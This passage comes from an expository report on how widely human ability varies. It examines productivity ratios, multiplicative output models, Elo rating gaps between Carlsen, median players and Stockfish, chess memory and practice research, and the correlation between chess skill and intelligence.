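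| High | 48% | 15 |

The ratio for simple jobs comes out close to Wechsler's two or three to one, and it rises with complexity, as his did. These results depend heavily on the assumed distribution of output. If output itself followed a normal curve, the ratio for jobs of medium complexity would be 49, and the weakest workers in complex jobs would have negative output.

Psychologists disagree about how common extreme gaps are. Ernest O'Boyle and Herman Aguinis argued in 2012 that in research, entertainment, politics and sport, a few stars produce far more than a normal curve would allow. James Beck and colleagues replied that the choice of measure can create this pattern. Counts of rare successes, such as awards or articles in leading journals, put most people near zero and a few far above it, even if the underlying performance follows a normal curve. Both can be right, because O'Boyle and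 Aguinis described results, while Beck and colleagues asked what those results reveal about the people. The reply matters more for judging how widely human ability varies.

The claim that the best programmers are ten times as productive as the worst has a similar weakness. It comes largely from an experiment, published by Harold Sackman and colleagues in 1968, that was designed to compare two ways of using a computer. The differences between individual programmers were much larger than the difference between the two methods, and people have quoted them ever since. Lutz Prechelt later reanalysed the data and called the ratio wrong and misleading. Dividing the slowest time by the fastest lets one programmer who gets stuck on a bug determine the result. It also gives larger ratios when more people are tested, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who gets stuck. Prechelt preferred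 to compare the slower part of a group with the faster part, which gives a much smaller gap.

### How small differences multiply

Wechsler's small ratios and Shockley's large ones can both be correct if output is the product of several factors. Gwern suggests that publishing may depend on intelligence multiplied by ideas, work and so on, with people differing by two to three times on each. One reason to multiply the factors rather than add them is that a person with zero on any of them would publish no papers.

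Suppose output is the product of six factors, and each spans 2.5 times between three standard deviations below the middle and three above. Suppose also that the logarithm of each factor follows a normal curve. If the factors are independent, so that people who are high on one are no more likely to be high on another, the range of output follows in four steps:

1. The natural logarithm of 2.5 is 0.916. This covers six standard deviations, so one standard deviation of each factor is 0.153 on the logarithmic scale.
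2. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the logarithm of output is the sum of the six logarithms.
3. The variances of independent factors add up. The standard deviation of the sum is therefore √6 × 0.153, or 0.374.
4. Six of these standard deviations make 2.24, and e^2.24 is about 9.4.

Output at the top of the same interval is then about 9.4 times output at the bottom (2.5^√6). The ratio isn't larger because hardly anybody is near the top on all six factors at once. Somebody with three times the usual number of ideas, for example, will mostly be ordinary in other ways.

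If the factors are perfectly correlated, the person who is highest on one is highest on all of them. The standard deviations themselves then add up, to 6 × 0.153 or 0.916, and six of those make 5.5. Output spans 2.5^6, or about 244 times. For a correlation of *r* between every pair of factors, the general formula is:

range of output = 2.5^√(6 + 30*r*)

A correlation of 0.4 gives a gap of about 49 times, close to Shockley's fifty. The match is partly a coincidence, since the number of factors and their range are both invented. But it shows that a fiftyfold gap in papers doesn't require anyone to be fifty times better at anything. The size of the gap also depends heavily on the factors being multiplied. If the same six independent factors were added with equal weight, output would span only about 1.5 times, less than the range of any one factor.

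None of this proves that output works this way. Gwern himself asks why people couldn't differ 10,000-fold on one step that dominates all the others. Someone would have to measure the factors separately to rule this out. The calculation makes large gaps in output much weaker evidence for a wide range of ability, but not evidence for a narrow one.

### Why output can't isolate ability

In a product, ability is only one of the factors. One might write it like this:

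output = ability × training × opportunity × effort

This model has two more factors than the model of skill at the start of the report, and it multiplies them instead of adding them. Suppose one researcher publishes 16 papers and another publishes one. The first may have twice as much of each of the four factors, since 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 is 16. Or the two may be equally able, well trained and hard-working, but the first has 16 times the opportunity because she runs a large laboratory and puts her name on its papers. As with the champion and the casual player, we can't tell from the results alone which is true.

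To learn more, one has to change one of the factors and see what happens to the spread. Changing how people are paid is one way to change their effort. Schmidt and Hunter found that output varies less between workers paid for each item (piece-rate) than between workers paid by the hour, and concluded in 1983 that incentive pay narrows the differences. Judiesch and Schmidt (2000) re-examined that finding in *Between-worker variability in output under piece-rate versus hourly pay systems*. If Schmidt and Hunter were right, part of the gap under hourly pay comes from some people not trying very hard. The comparison is open to doubt, though, because workers who choose piece-rate jobs may be more alike to begin with.

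Opportunity can also change the spread. Aguinis and colleagues (2015) found a smaller proportion of star performers in work with a low limit on how much anyone can produce. On an assembly line that moves at a fixed speed, the most gifted worker can't produce much more than the others, so a study of output there would find a narrow range however widely the workers differed in ability. In a field where one success brings money and assistants for the next, a small early advantage could grow into a very large gap.

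The gap in output is usually larger than the gap in ability if output rises in proportion to ability and the other factors vary independently of ability or along with it. But it can be smaller if output has a ceiling or if less able people compensate by working harder, so it isn't a firm upper limit on the gap in ability. Shockley's fiftyfold gap could therefore come from researchers who are almost equally able or from researchers who differ enormously in ability.

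## What does a gap in chess ratings measure?

Chess avoids some of these problems. Both players start with the same pieces, and neither needs a laboratory. Chess also has a ready-made scale in the Elo rating, which the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised for the United States Chess Federation. A formula turns the difference between two ratings into each player's expected score per game, with a win counting as 1, a draw as half and a loss as 0:

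expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(difference/400))

Two players with equal ratings should each score 0.5 per game on average, while a player rated 200 points above the opponent should score 0.76 and the opponent 0.24. The stronger player's expected score divided by the weaker player's is 10^(gap/400), where the gap is the stronger player's rating minus the weaker player's, so every additional 400 points multiplies this ratio by ten.

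Arguments about the human range involve much larger gaps. Participants in the LessWrong discussion put Magnus Carlsen, who has reached the highest rating of any human player, at 2850 and the median player at 1000. With a gap of 1,850 rating points, Carlsen should score 10^(1850/400), or about 42,000, game points for every one the median player scores. One participant cited a rating of 3620 for the chess program Stockfish 15, which is 770 points above Carlsen and gives a ratio of 10^(770/400), or about 84 to 1.

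### Why large gaps are unreliable

Nobody has observed either ratio. To score 42,000 to 1, Carlsen would have to win all but one of about 21,000 games and draw the other. At four games a day, the match would last more than 14 years. A few draws caused by illness or boredom would make the prediction badly wrong, but they wouldn't reflect how well either player understands chess.

The ratio also depends on the assumed curve. Elo originally assumed that a player's performance varies from game to game along a normal curve. For a 200-point lead, his version gives the same 76% as the formula, so the two are hard to tell apart from ordinary tournament games. But for a 1,850-point lead, his version gives odds of around 20 billion to 1 instead of 42,000 to 1.

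The International Chess Federation, FIDE, uses tables based on Elo's version, and FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system* describes the formula as only a close approximation to them. The current regulations (FIDE, 2023) round the expected score to 1.0 for any gap above 735 points, which includes both of our cases. ChessBase's *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* gives the example of a grandmaster rated 2650 who gains nothing by beating a player rated 1900, because the expected score is already 1.0.

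Few games take place across such wide gaps, since most players prefer opponents near their own level. The ratings connect Carlsen to a weak club player through a long chain of people who each played somebody a little stronger. If A outscores B by 10 to 1 and B outscores C by 10 to 1, the formula predicts that A will outscore C by 100 to 1, but one participant in the discussion pointed out that this isn't guaranteed.

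In 2023 the chess statistician Jeff Sonas reported that weaker players were scoring better against stronger ones than their ratings predicted. FIDE adopted his remedy in March 2024 and raised every rating below 2000 by 40% of its distance from 2000, so a player rated 1000 moved up to 1400. The ratio of Carlsen's predicted score to that player's fell from 42,000 to about 4,200, although neither player's skill had changed.

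Another problem with the Stockfish comparison is that human and engine ratings come from separate pools of players. Only differences within a pool affect the predictions. If the people who run an engine list added 500 points to every program, the list would predict games between programs just as well, but Stockfish would appear 500 points further ahead of Carlsen. Only games between people and programs can establish the distance between the two lists, and few grandmasters now play serious matches against a top engine. The 84 to 1 figure is therefore a rough guess, though it's safe to say the engine is much stronger.

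### Is the gap above the median a hundred times larger?

The original poster in the LessWrong discussion used chess to argue for a wide human range. He estimated that the gap between Carlsen and the median person is 10 to 1,000 times the gap between the median person and a weak one. When challenged, he assumed a rating of 0 for the weak person and calculated that the median person should outscore the weak one by 10^2.5, or 316, to 1, and that Carlsen should outscore the median person by 42,000 to 1. The second ratio is 133 times the first.

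His critic accepted the arithmetic but not the conclusion. In rating points, he said, the upper gap is 1,850 and the lower gap is 1,000, so the upper gap is less than twice as large. A player as far above the median person as the median person is above the weak one would be rated 2000. Another step of the same size would reach 3000, which is higher than Carlsen's rating. It would therefore be odd to call the upper gap 133 times as large as the lower one.

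There is also a third way to compare the gaps, using the expected scores themselves:

| Measure | Median person against weak person | Carlsen against median person | Second divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating points | 1,000 | 1,850 | 1.85 |
| Ratio of expected scores | 316 to 1 | 42,000 to 1 | 133 |
| Expected score per game | 99.7% | 99.998% | 1.003 |

The author replied that rating is a logarithmic scale, so measuring chess ability requires undoing the logarithm. The critic doubted that rating was the logarithm of any underlying quantity. He gave the example of a player who gains 50 points by solving puzzles and then another 50 by studying openings. It seems natural to say that the two together improved the player twice as much as either alone. On the author's scale, the first 50 points multiply the player's odds by 1.33 and the full 100 multiply them by 1.78, so the whole improvement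 is only 1.33 times the first half.

The critic has the stronger argument, at least for diagrams like Yudkowsky's. Distances along a line add up, as rating points do, whereas odds multiply. But this doesn't make rating points a true measure of ability. One could replace every rating by its exponential, change the formula to match, and predict the same results for every game. We therefore can't determine from game results, however many we have, which of the two scales is the real one.

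The author's claim that Carlsen is closer to perfect play than to the median person looks plausible in rating points, since his 770-point gap to Stockfish is less than half his 1,850-point gap to the median person. But Stockfish isn't perfect, and its successors may be stronger. Draws may also hide part of the distance to perfect play. Suppose an engine can always force a draw with white, even against a perfect opponent, but loses every game with black. It would score 25% against perfect play, so the perfect player could be rated at most 191 points higher, however much more it understood. Perfect play might then be close to the best engines in rating simply because chess allows draws.

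### Tasks chosen because people differ at them

The author conceded that feats such as inventing general relativity made his argument circular, and used broader activities instead, such as research in mathematics and algorithms. He argued that weak people can't do these at all, and that median people contribute so little that they are still much closer to the weak than to the best.

This reduces the circularity without removing it. His critic suggested that most mental tasks require some minimum of brainpower, below which everyone fails. We wouldn't find a task interesting if everyone could do it easily, and we hardly think of tasks that nobody can do, so the tasks that come to mind mostly have their minimum somewhere inside the human range. On such a task, a mouse, a chimpanzee and a good part of humanity will all score zero while Einstein does well, even if the human range is narrow.

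Chess is less open to this objection, since almost anybody can learn the rules. But people also chose chess as a contest, and a game becomes famous partly because it separates stronger players from weaker ones. Noughts and crosses has no world championship because any two careful adults will draw every game. Famous games are therefore likely to show larger gaps between people than mental tasks in general.

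### Longer games stretch the scale

The rating gap between two players depends on the game as well as the players. Suppose one player wins 60% of single games against another, with no draws. The odds are 1.5 to 1, which corresponds to a lead of 70 points. Now suppose the ratings are based on best-of-nine matches, which a player wins by winning five games. If the games are independent, the better player wins about 73% of matches and leads by about 176 points. The lead is two and a half times as large even though both players play as they did before.

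The stretching isn't uniform. A player who leads by 400 points in single games would lead by about 1,300 in nine-game contests. The larger gap is 5.7 times the smaller one in single games and 7.4 times the smaller one in nine-game contests. So even if we accept rating points as the right unit, the ratio between two gaps depends on the format.

Luck has the opposite effect. The forum post *Fixing the arbitrariness of game depth* describes a hypothetical game called "coin-chess", in which the players first flip a three-sided coin. On one side the first player wins, on another the second player wins, and on the third they play a game of chess. The player who wins 60% of ordinary games would win 53% of coin-chess contests, a lead of 23 points. Carlsen would win at most two contests in three against a complete beginner, a lead of 120 points. The range of human ratings would therefore be much narrower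 in coin-chess, even though it demands as much knowledge as ordinary chess.

The post proposes a different unit, the difference between how well a person plays when trying hard and when playing half-heartedly. A gap of five units in chess would also be five units in coin-chess and in a best of nine, if people play enough rounds to even out the luck. One commenter objected that a contest over who is taller would then be extremely deep, because people differ in height and can't do much about it by trying. The unit removes the effect of luck and match length, but it makes the size of the gap depend on how much difference effort makes.

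### How widely do ratings spread in other games?

Duersch, Lambrecht and Oechssler (2020), in *Measuring skill and chance in games*, applied one rating method to large collections of results. They wanted to know which games courts should treat as gambling, and used the standard deviation of the ratings as a measure of skill. They also made a real version of coin-chess by replacing a random half of the results in a database of more than four million chess games with chance outcomes. These are some of their figures for people who had played at least 25 times:

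| Game | Standard deviation in rating points | Expected score of a player one standard deviation ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 279 | 83% |
| Tennis | 219 | 78% |
| Chess | 172 | 73% |
| Chess with half the results random | 45 | 56% |
| Backgammon | 25 | 54% |
| Two-player poker | 23 | 53% |

Randomizing half the results cut the spread in chess ratings to about a quarter of its original size, even though the players were the same. The narrow spread in poker therefore doesn't show that poker players are nearly equal in ability. A single poker match involves so much luck that even large differences in skill barely affect who wins.

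The order of the top three is harder to interpret. Heidelberg University's *Skat and Poker*, a summary of the research, says that Go involves even more skill than chess. But the Go results come from a website open to anybody, the chess results from a database of tournament games, and the tennis results from professional tournaments. A tennis match also has many points, so a small advantage on each point grows over the match, much as it does in a best of nine. When Duersch and colleagues included people with fewer than 25 matches, the standard deviations became 143 for tennis, 140 for Go and 124 for chess. Tennis moved ahead of Go, and most of the difference between the three games disappeared. Newcomers reduce the spread because everybody starts at the same rating and it takes a number of results to move them away from it.

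Jerdee and Newman (2023), in *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies*, counted levels of skill instead. One level is the gap at which the better player wins 73% of the time, or about 174 Elo points. In 1980, the backgammon champion William Robertie had proposed counting how many steps of roughly this size separate a game's best player from its worst. By his method, chess has eleven or twelve levels between a beginner at 800 and a champion at 2800.

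Jerdee and Newman object, much as Prechelt did about programmers, that this number tends to grow with the number of people compared. They therefore estimate the levels between a typical pair of competitors:

| Competition | Levels between a typical pair |
|---|---|
| Scrabble | 0.68 |
| Basketball | 1.01 |
| Chess | 1.17 |
| Tennis | 1.44 |
| Soccer | 1.73 |

Chess is shallower than soccer by this measure, but few people would conclude that soccer demands more thought. The soccer figure compares national teams, while the chess figure comes from regular players on one website, and the researchers removed all draws from both. They warn that the measure depends on who competes as well as on the game, so a tournament for grandmasters has few levels even though chess as a whole has many.

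### Who is missing from the ratings?

These figures all leave out most of humanity. To enter the FIDE list, a person needs at least five games against rated opponents and an initial rating of 1400 or more, and FIDE treats anyone who later drops below 1400 as unrated. The people on the list have joined a club or entered a tournament, and most have practised for years, so the list's median describes only people who like chess enough to compete.

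The LessWrong discussion treats the median chess player and the median human as the same person. The rating of 1000 was a rough figure for a player. The median human may not know how the knight moves, and so may not have a rating at all. If we assign a very low one, the gap to Carlsen becomes enormous, but much of it then reflects never having learned the game.

A gap in skill can be a misleading measure of intelligence, as languages show. A five-year-old in Budapest speaks Hungarian far better than almost everybody on Earth, and the median human can't speak it at all. By the reasoning used for chess, the median human would be closer to a chimpanzee than to this child. We don't conclude that the child is a genius, because we know other children would speak just as well if they had grown up there.

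We don't know how far apart people's chess ratings would be if everyone had the same training. Of two adults who have never played, one might reach 1200 after five years of lessons and the other 2000. Today both would lose to any regular player, and a rating list would either omit them or place them together at the bottom. The dispute about ability concerns differences like this 800-point gap, which would show up only if both took the lessons.

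## What does training change in a chess player?

Five years of lessons would probably leave both of those adults' memory and speed of thought much the same. They would mainly gain knowledge of chess positions. The evidence for this goes back to 1946, when Adriaan de Groot, a Dutch psychologist and strong chess player, published a study of how players choose their moves.

De Groot asked players to think aloud over a position. According to Chase and Simon's summary in *Perception in Chess* (1973), masters considered about as many moves as weaker players, perhaps fewer, and didn't look noticeably further ahead. But they considered good moves, while weaker players spent a lot of time working out the consequences of bad ones. *Expertise-dependent perceptual performance in chess tasks with varying complexity* notes that critics have objected to de Groot's small sample.

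He found a much clearer difference in memory. After looking at an unfamiliar position from a real game for five seconds or less, masters and grandmasters could put about 23 or 24 of 25 pieces back on the right squares. Players below master level did far worse.

### What a master remembers

William Chase and Herbert Simon repeated the memory test with three people: a master, a good amateur ("Class A", a rating of about 1800 to 2000) and a beginner. Each saw a position for five seconds and then rebuilt it on an empty board. Some positions came from real games, and others had the same pieces scattered at random. These are the results for real middle-game positions, which had 24 to 26 pieces:

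| | Master | Class A player | Beginner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces placed correctly at the first attempt | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| Number of groups recalled | 7.7 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Pieces in the first group | 3.8 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

With random positions, all three players did worse than the beginner had done with real positions, and their scores were unrelated to their playing strength. If the master simply had a better memory, he should have scored highest on this test too.

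Chase and Simon explained the result with "chunks", familiar groups of pieces that a player stores in long-term memory and recognizes as a unit. Everyone's short-term memory holds only a handful of items, but a master can remember a castled king and its pawns as one item, while a beginner needs one for almost every piece.

To find the chunks, the researchers filmed the players and timed the pauses between placing one piece and the next. Consecutive pieces placed within two seconds of each other usually defended each other, stood side by side or had the same colour. Pieces separated by a longer pause had such relations little more often than chance would predict. The same pattern appeared when players copied a position they could see and the researchers grouped the pieces placed after each glance at it. More than three quarters of the master's chunks were pawn chains, castled kings or clusters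 of pieces of one colour.

The master recalled more chunks as well as larger ones, contrary to the prediction that everyone would recall the same number. Chase and Simon suggested that he might have organized chunks into larger patterns, or filled gaps from his general knowledge of such positions. Later work supports the idea of larger patterns. In one experiment using a computer display, masters put back groups of up to 15 pieces at a time.

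The study tested only three people, one of them a master, so it proves little by itself, but its main result has held up well. *Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill* says that experts in many other fields also remember more than novices when the material has its normal structure.

The result for random positions needed a correction. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, combined earlier experiments and found that stronger players remember slightly more, though the difference is too small to show up reliably in a test of three people. The chunk theory predicts this difference, because scattering the pieces will sometimes leave two or three of them in a familiar arrangement by luck, and a master knows more arrangements. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific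 random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, found a similar advantage in other fields. This is good evidence for small stored patterns, since random positions contain no large ones, but it doesn't rule out that masters also have slightly better memories to begin with.

The theory also has to explain why masters choose better moves, not only why they remember positions. Gobet and Simon's *Templates in Chess Memory* (1996) describes how a familiar pattern can bring a plausible move to mind. A player who notices an open file, for example, will consider putting a rook on it. Patterns also help a player judge the positions they reach when calculating ahead. This would explain why de Groot's masters found better moves without searching more, and why strong players can still play well with almost no time to calculate. In a sample of Argentinian players, ratings for speed chess and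 ordinary chess correlated at 0.83. That fits the theory, but the correlation could also arise because people who calculate quickly do well at both.

So much of the gap between a champion and a casual player is in what they have stored in memory. This doesn't settle whether some people store it much faster than others.

### How many hours does it take?

In another article from 1973, Simon and Chase estimated that a master had spent between 10,000 and 50,000 hours on chess. Gobet and Campitelli (2007) tested this estimate with the same Argentinian sample in *The Role of Domain-Specific Practice, Handedness and Starting Age in Chess*. They asked 104 players, from weak amateurs to grandmasters, how many hours a week they had studied or played in each year of their lives. For 34 who had reached a rating of 2200, the usual threshold for a master, they added up the hours before reaching it.

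Players who reached master level needed an average of 11,053 hours of practice, but the fastest needed 3,016 and the slowest 23,608, almost eight times as many. Some players practised for more than 25,000 hours and never reached master level.

Hours have a true zero, so this ratio is meaningful, but like the ratio between the slowest and fastest programmers, it depends heavily on a few extreme cases. The standard deviation is safer to use. It is 5,538 hours, half the average. Some of that variation must come from bad memory. If 40% of the variance is random error, the true standard deviation falls to about 4,300 hours, or 39% of the average, which would mean the players still differed a great deal. The sample also leaves out everyone who tried and failed, and including them would make the differences larger.

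But an hour of practice isn't the same for everyone. In *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice* (2019), Anders Ericsson, the psychologist best known for arguing that practice makes experts, and his colleague Harwell reply that some of the slow players probably spent years playing casually without trying to improve. They give the range of solitary study as 1,612 to 14,196 hours, but those are Gobet and Campitelli's figures for practice with other people. Solitary study ranged from 728 to 16,120 hours, a ratio of 22, which leaves them even more variation to explain.

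Gobet and Campitelli also fitted a formula to the players' national ratings:

rating = 946 + 243 × log₁₀(hours of practice with others) + 168 if the player has had a coach

On this formula, ten times as much practice goes with 243 more rating points. A coached player with 1,000 hours should be rated about 1,840, and one with 10,000 hours about 2,090. Reaching 2200 would take about 29,000 hours, twice as many as the slowest master in the sample needed, so the masters differed from typical players in more than practice time. The formula probably understates the effect of practice, because errors in remembered hours flatten the slope. It is also based on differences between people, so it can't be used to work out how much any one of them would gain from another thousand hours.

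Starting age also mattered. About one in four of the players who took up chess seriously by age 12 became international masters or grandmasters, compared with one in 55 of those who started later. Early starters had higher ratings even after Gobet and Campitelli adjusted for hours of practice. Young brains may learn patterns more easily, but parents and coaches may also encourage the more talented children to start early. Magnus Carlsen said he hardly played until he was eight, and he became a grandmaster at 13, which few children would manage in five years however hard they tried.

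### How much of the difference is due to practice?

Ericsson, Ralf Krampe and Clemens Tesch-Römer made the strongest case for practice in 1993, in a study of violinists at a music academy. By the age of 20, the best group had practised for more than 10,000 hours on average, the good group for about 7,800 and the weakest for about 4,600. They concluded that differences in practice could largely account for differences in final performance. By practice they meant "deliberate practice", which is effortful work designed to improve performance, as opposed to playing for fun or for money. They allowed inherited differences a role in motivation and general activity, but not in cognitive ability.

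Ericsson had good reason to take training seriously, because in one of his earlier experiments a student who practised memorizing digits for more than 200 hours went from 7 digits to 79. But Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020), in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*, point out that improvement within one person doesn't explain why people differ. If everybody gets better with practice, but slow learners practise more because they have to, the people with the most hours could be the worst players, even though they would have been worse still without those hours.

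Macnamara et al. (2014), in *Deliberate Practice and Performance*, combined 88 studies of how practice relates to performance across people, with about 11,000 participants. They reported that practice accounted for 26% of the variance in performance in games, which they later corrected to 24%. The corrected figures for other fields were 23% for music, 20% for sports, 5% for education and 1% for professions. For chess alone, Hambrick, Oswald and colleagues (2014), in *Deliberate practice*, found an average correlation of 0.49 in six studies. That also corresponds to 24% of the variance, or 34% after a correction for unreliable measurements.

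Ericsson replied that most of the 88 studies hadn't measured deliberate practice. By his original definition, a teacher must design the practice for the individual student, who then works alone with a clear goal and immediate feedback. Nursing lectures and team training don't qualify. He and Harwell called solitary work without a teacher "purposeful practice" and playing games "naïve practice". When they kept only results that compared deliberate or purposeful practice with a repeatable measure of performance, the share due to practice rose to 29%. After correcting for unreliable measurements, they put it at 61%.

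Hambrick and colleagues answer that the definition of deliberate practice keeps changing. Ericsson had at various times counted practice that performers designed themselves, and he had cited some of the studies he now rejected, including one of chess players, as evidence for his theory. In Ericsson and Harwell's own results, practice with a teacher correlated with performance at 0.56 and practice without one at 0.51, a gap that chance could easily produce. Naïve practice did seem less useful, with a correlation of 0.39 in the studies that allowed a comparison.

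For games, the two sides actually agree about the raw numbers. Ericsson and Harwell's stricter selection gives a correlation of 0.50, or a share of 25%, against Macnamara's 24%. They disagree about how far to correct it:

corrected share = raw share / (reliability of practice hours × reliability of performance)

A reliability of 1 would mean no random error. Ericsson and Harwell assume 0.6 for remembered hours and 0.8 for performance, which raises the share of differences in game performance explained by practice from 25% to 52%. Hambrick and colleagues assume 0.8 for the hours, which gives 39% if performance stays at 0.8. So whether practice explains most of the difference between players or well under half depends largely on how accurately people remember their practice from years ago.

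Nobody knows very accurately how reliable players' estimates of their past practice are. In one study, chess players kept diaries for three weeks spread over a year, and the diaries correlated at 0.60 with the players' estimates for that year. Estimates for a decade earlier are probably worse, which favours Ericsson's larger correction. But the correction formula assumes that the errors are random. If strong players tend to exaggerate how hard they worked, perhaps because they assume their success required it, the raw correlation between practice and skill is already too high. Macnamara et al. found that practice accounted for 20% of the variance in performance when researchers interviewed people about their past, 12% when they used questionnaires and only 5% when people or computers logged practice as it happened. This pattern may reflect exaggeration, but the three kinds of study also differed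 in other ways.

Even an exact figure for the share of variance in skill explained by practice wouldn't separate practice from talent, because able players may practise more and people who keep losing tend to give up. The rest of the variance includes coaching, starting age, luck and the quality of practice, as well as ability. *The role of practice in chess* (Campitelli and Gobet, 2007) found that reading chess books and using game databases helped players reach a high level, but playing against programs did not.

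These studies also include only people who already play. Ericsson and Harwell point out that practice would account for much more of the variance if the studies included the many adults who have never studied chess. Lack of practice explains why most people are bad at chess, but not why one serious player needs 3,000 hours and another needs 23,000.

### The Polgár sisters

People who think that training can make almost anyone a champion often point to the Polgár sisters. László Polgár, a Hungarian educator, believed that upbringing makes geniuses and set out to prove it with his daughters. Susan became women's world champion, Judit reached the world's top ten and Sofia became an international master. Gobet and Campitelli mention that Judit began intensive practice at four and became a grandmaster at 15. A reader commenting on Research Live's *10,000 hours to genius theory questioned* argued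 that Polgár had better data than the psychologists.

Polgár's experiment had three children and no control group, but it is still useful evidence because he chose it before he could know whether his daughters had any talent. Suppose that a share *p* of children could reach the sisters' level with the same upbringing, and that the three sisters were independent draws. The chance that all three succeed is then *p*³. This is one in a billion if only one child in a thousand has the talent, and one in eight if half of all children have it. The sisters' success therefore makes it hard to believe that the necessary talent is extremely rare.

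But the Polgár sisters share about half of the genes that vary between people, so if one had unusual talent, the others were more likely to have it too. We also hear about them because they succeeded, and few newspapers would cover children who trained for ten years and became average club players. The sisters also didn't end up equally strong. This might reflect differences in talent, but their training also differed, since the younger two grew up with an older sister who was already a strong player.

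### Does chess make people more intelligent?

If chess training improved thinking in general, a champion's skill would partly reflect intelligence that chess had created. The memory experiments give some reason to doubt that training has this general effect, since years of practice hardly helped the master remember pieces arranged at random.

Studies of school chess lessons at first looked more encouraging. Rajawat's *Does Chess Improve Math Skills?* reports that Sala and Gobet combined 24 of them in 2016 and found an average gain of about a third of a standard deviation, which would be about five points on an IQ scale. But many of these studies were weak. *School Chess Fails PR Test*, an article on Chess.com, mentions an Italian study in which the groups had selected themselves, so the children who learned chess may have been keener or more able from the start. Comparing chess with ordinary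 lessons also can't show that chess itself helped, because children may just respond well to something new.

*Does teaching children how to play cognitively demanding games improve their educational attainment?* (Jerrim, Macmillan and colleagues, 2017) reports a large trial in England that dealt with the problem of selection by randomly assigning whole schools either to receive chess lessons or to carry on as usual. The Education Endowment Foundation's *Chess in Primary Schools* puts the trial at 100 schools and 4,009 pupils. Children aged nine and ten had about 30 hours of chess over a school year, usually in place of subjects such as music or PE. They took national tests a year after the lessons ended, and Jerrim and colleagues found no evidence of any effect on mathematics, reading or science.

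The Chess.com article objects that 30 hours is very little and that the teaching may have varied in quality. Both objections are reasonable. The average master in Gobet and Campitelli's sample had practised more than 350 times as long. The trial also couldn't detect a benefit that faded within a year, and its school tests weren't intelligence tests. Rajawat, who writes for a chess school, cites a Danish study in which children who had chess instead of one mathematics lesson a week gained 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations in mathematics. That would be a useful result if others could repeat it, but a gain of that size is equivalent to less than three IQ points.

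The English trial is good evidence that a short course of chess doesn't make children noticeably better at school. It is harder to find out whether 10,000 hours would do more, because nobody can randomly assign children to play chess for years. If strong players score well on intelligence tests, they may have done so before they learned chess.

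## How closely does chess skill track general intelligence?

Psychologists have looked for a link between chess and intelligence for about a century, with mixed results. *Does Chess Need Intelligence?* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2007) describes two studies that seem to contradict each other. In 1927 Djakow, Petrowski and Rudik tested eight grandmasters, including several world champions, and found them no better than non-players on measures of general intelligence and visual memory. In 1992 Frydman and Lynn tested 33 of Belgium's best young players, aged 11 on average, and found an average IQ of about 120. In 2007 Ericsson and two co-authors wrote in the *Harvard Business Review* that IQ and expert performance in chess are uncorrelated.

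### The average over 19 studies

Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues (2016), in *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill*, combined the available evidence. They searched published and unpublished work up to March 2016 and looked through 2,287 articles. To be included, a study needed at least one measure of mental ability, at least one measure of chess skill, and a correlation between the two that the researchers had reported, could supply or had given enough data to calculate. Nineteen studies qualified, with 1,779 people in total. The average correlations were:

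| Mental ability | Typical test | Correlation with chess skill | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning (solving new problems) | Raven's Matrices | 0.24 | 0.18 to 0.30 |
| Short-term memory | Digit span | 0.25 | 0.13 to 0.37 |
| Processing speed | Timed comparisons of letter strings | 0.24 | 0.08 to 0.39 |
| Acquired knowledge | Vocabulary | 0.22 | 0.11 to 0.32 |
| Average of these four | | 0.24 | 0.19 to 0.28 |
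| Full IQ | | 0.10 | −0.19 to 0.38 |

The low figure for full IQ comes from only six results. One is a correlation of −0.51 among 23 very strong child players, and without it the average rises to 0.24.

Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues (2018) published a correction under the same title because they had misapplied a formula for handling several results from the same players. The overall average correlation fell from 0.24 to 0.22. The correlations for acquired knowledge and processing speed were no longer statistically significant, but those for reasoning and memory remained so.

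If the true correlation is 0.24, a study of 25 players, the size of one that found no link, will fail to reach statistical significance about four times in five. Small samples are therefore enough to explain the contradictory results.

When Burgoyne and colleagues grouped the tests by content, chess skill correlated at 0.35 with numerical ability, 0.19 with verbal ability and 0.13 with visual and spatial ability. The low correlation with visual and spatial ability is surprising, because players have to imagine pieces moving on a board. Alfred Binet was similarly surprised in 1893, when he studied blindfold chess players. He expected them to picture the board in detail, but even the best told him that what they had in mind was abstract.

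### What does a share of 6% mean?

A correlation of 0.24 means that ability accounts for only about 6% of the variance in chess skill. A player who is one standard deviation above another in ability will, on average, be 0.24 standard deviations better at chess. Burgoyne and colleagues take 200 points as the usual standard deviation of Elo ratings, so this is a lead of 48 points, enough to score 57% against the other player. If two players are picked at random, the one with the better test result will be the better chess player about 58% of the time, provided that both measures are normally distributed.

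If the same correlation holds at the extremes, a champion four standard deviations above the average player in skill should be about 0.96 standard deviations, or 14 IQ points, above that player in ability. That difference in ability predicts only 0.23 of the four standard deviations in skill, which is again 6%. A large gap in chess skill is therefore poor evidence of a large gap in general intelligence.

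However, practice doesn't explain all of the other 94%. Hours of practice are associated with about a quarter of the differences in skill, before correcting for players misremembering their hours. Some of the rest may be talent that helps at chess but doesn't show up in an intelligence test, and some is measurement error. If the tests of ability and of chess skill each have a reliability of 0.8, correcting for that error raises the correlation to 0.30 and intelligence's share of the differences to 9%.

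The figure also describes only people who play chess. *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, a review of research on chess, music and memory training, reports that chess players are half a standard deviation above non-players in overall mental ability. Burgoyne and colleagues had full IQ scores from five studies, in which players averaged 120.5. Judging by school chess lessons, playing chess doesn't raise intelligence much, so brighter people are probably more likely to take up the game or stay with it. A correlation among players doesn't measure that tendency. Like any variance share, the 6% also doesn't measure how far apart people are in ability.

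### Children and adults

The average of 0.24 combines groups with very different correlations. For fluid reasoning, the correlation was 0.32 in samples of young people and 0.11 in samples of adults. It was 0.32 among people without an official rating and 0.14 among people with one. These are nearly the same comparison, because all the adults had ratings and most of the young people had none.

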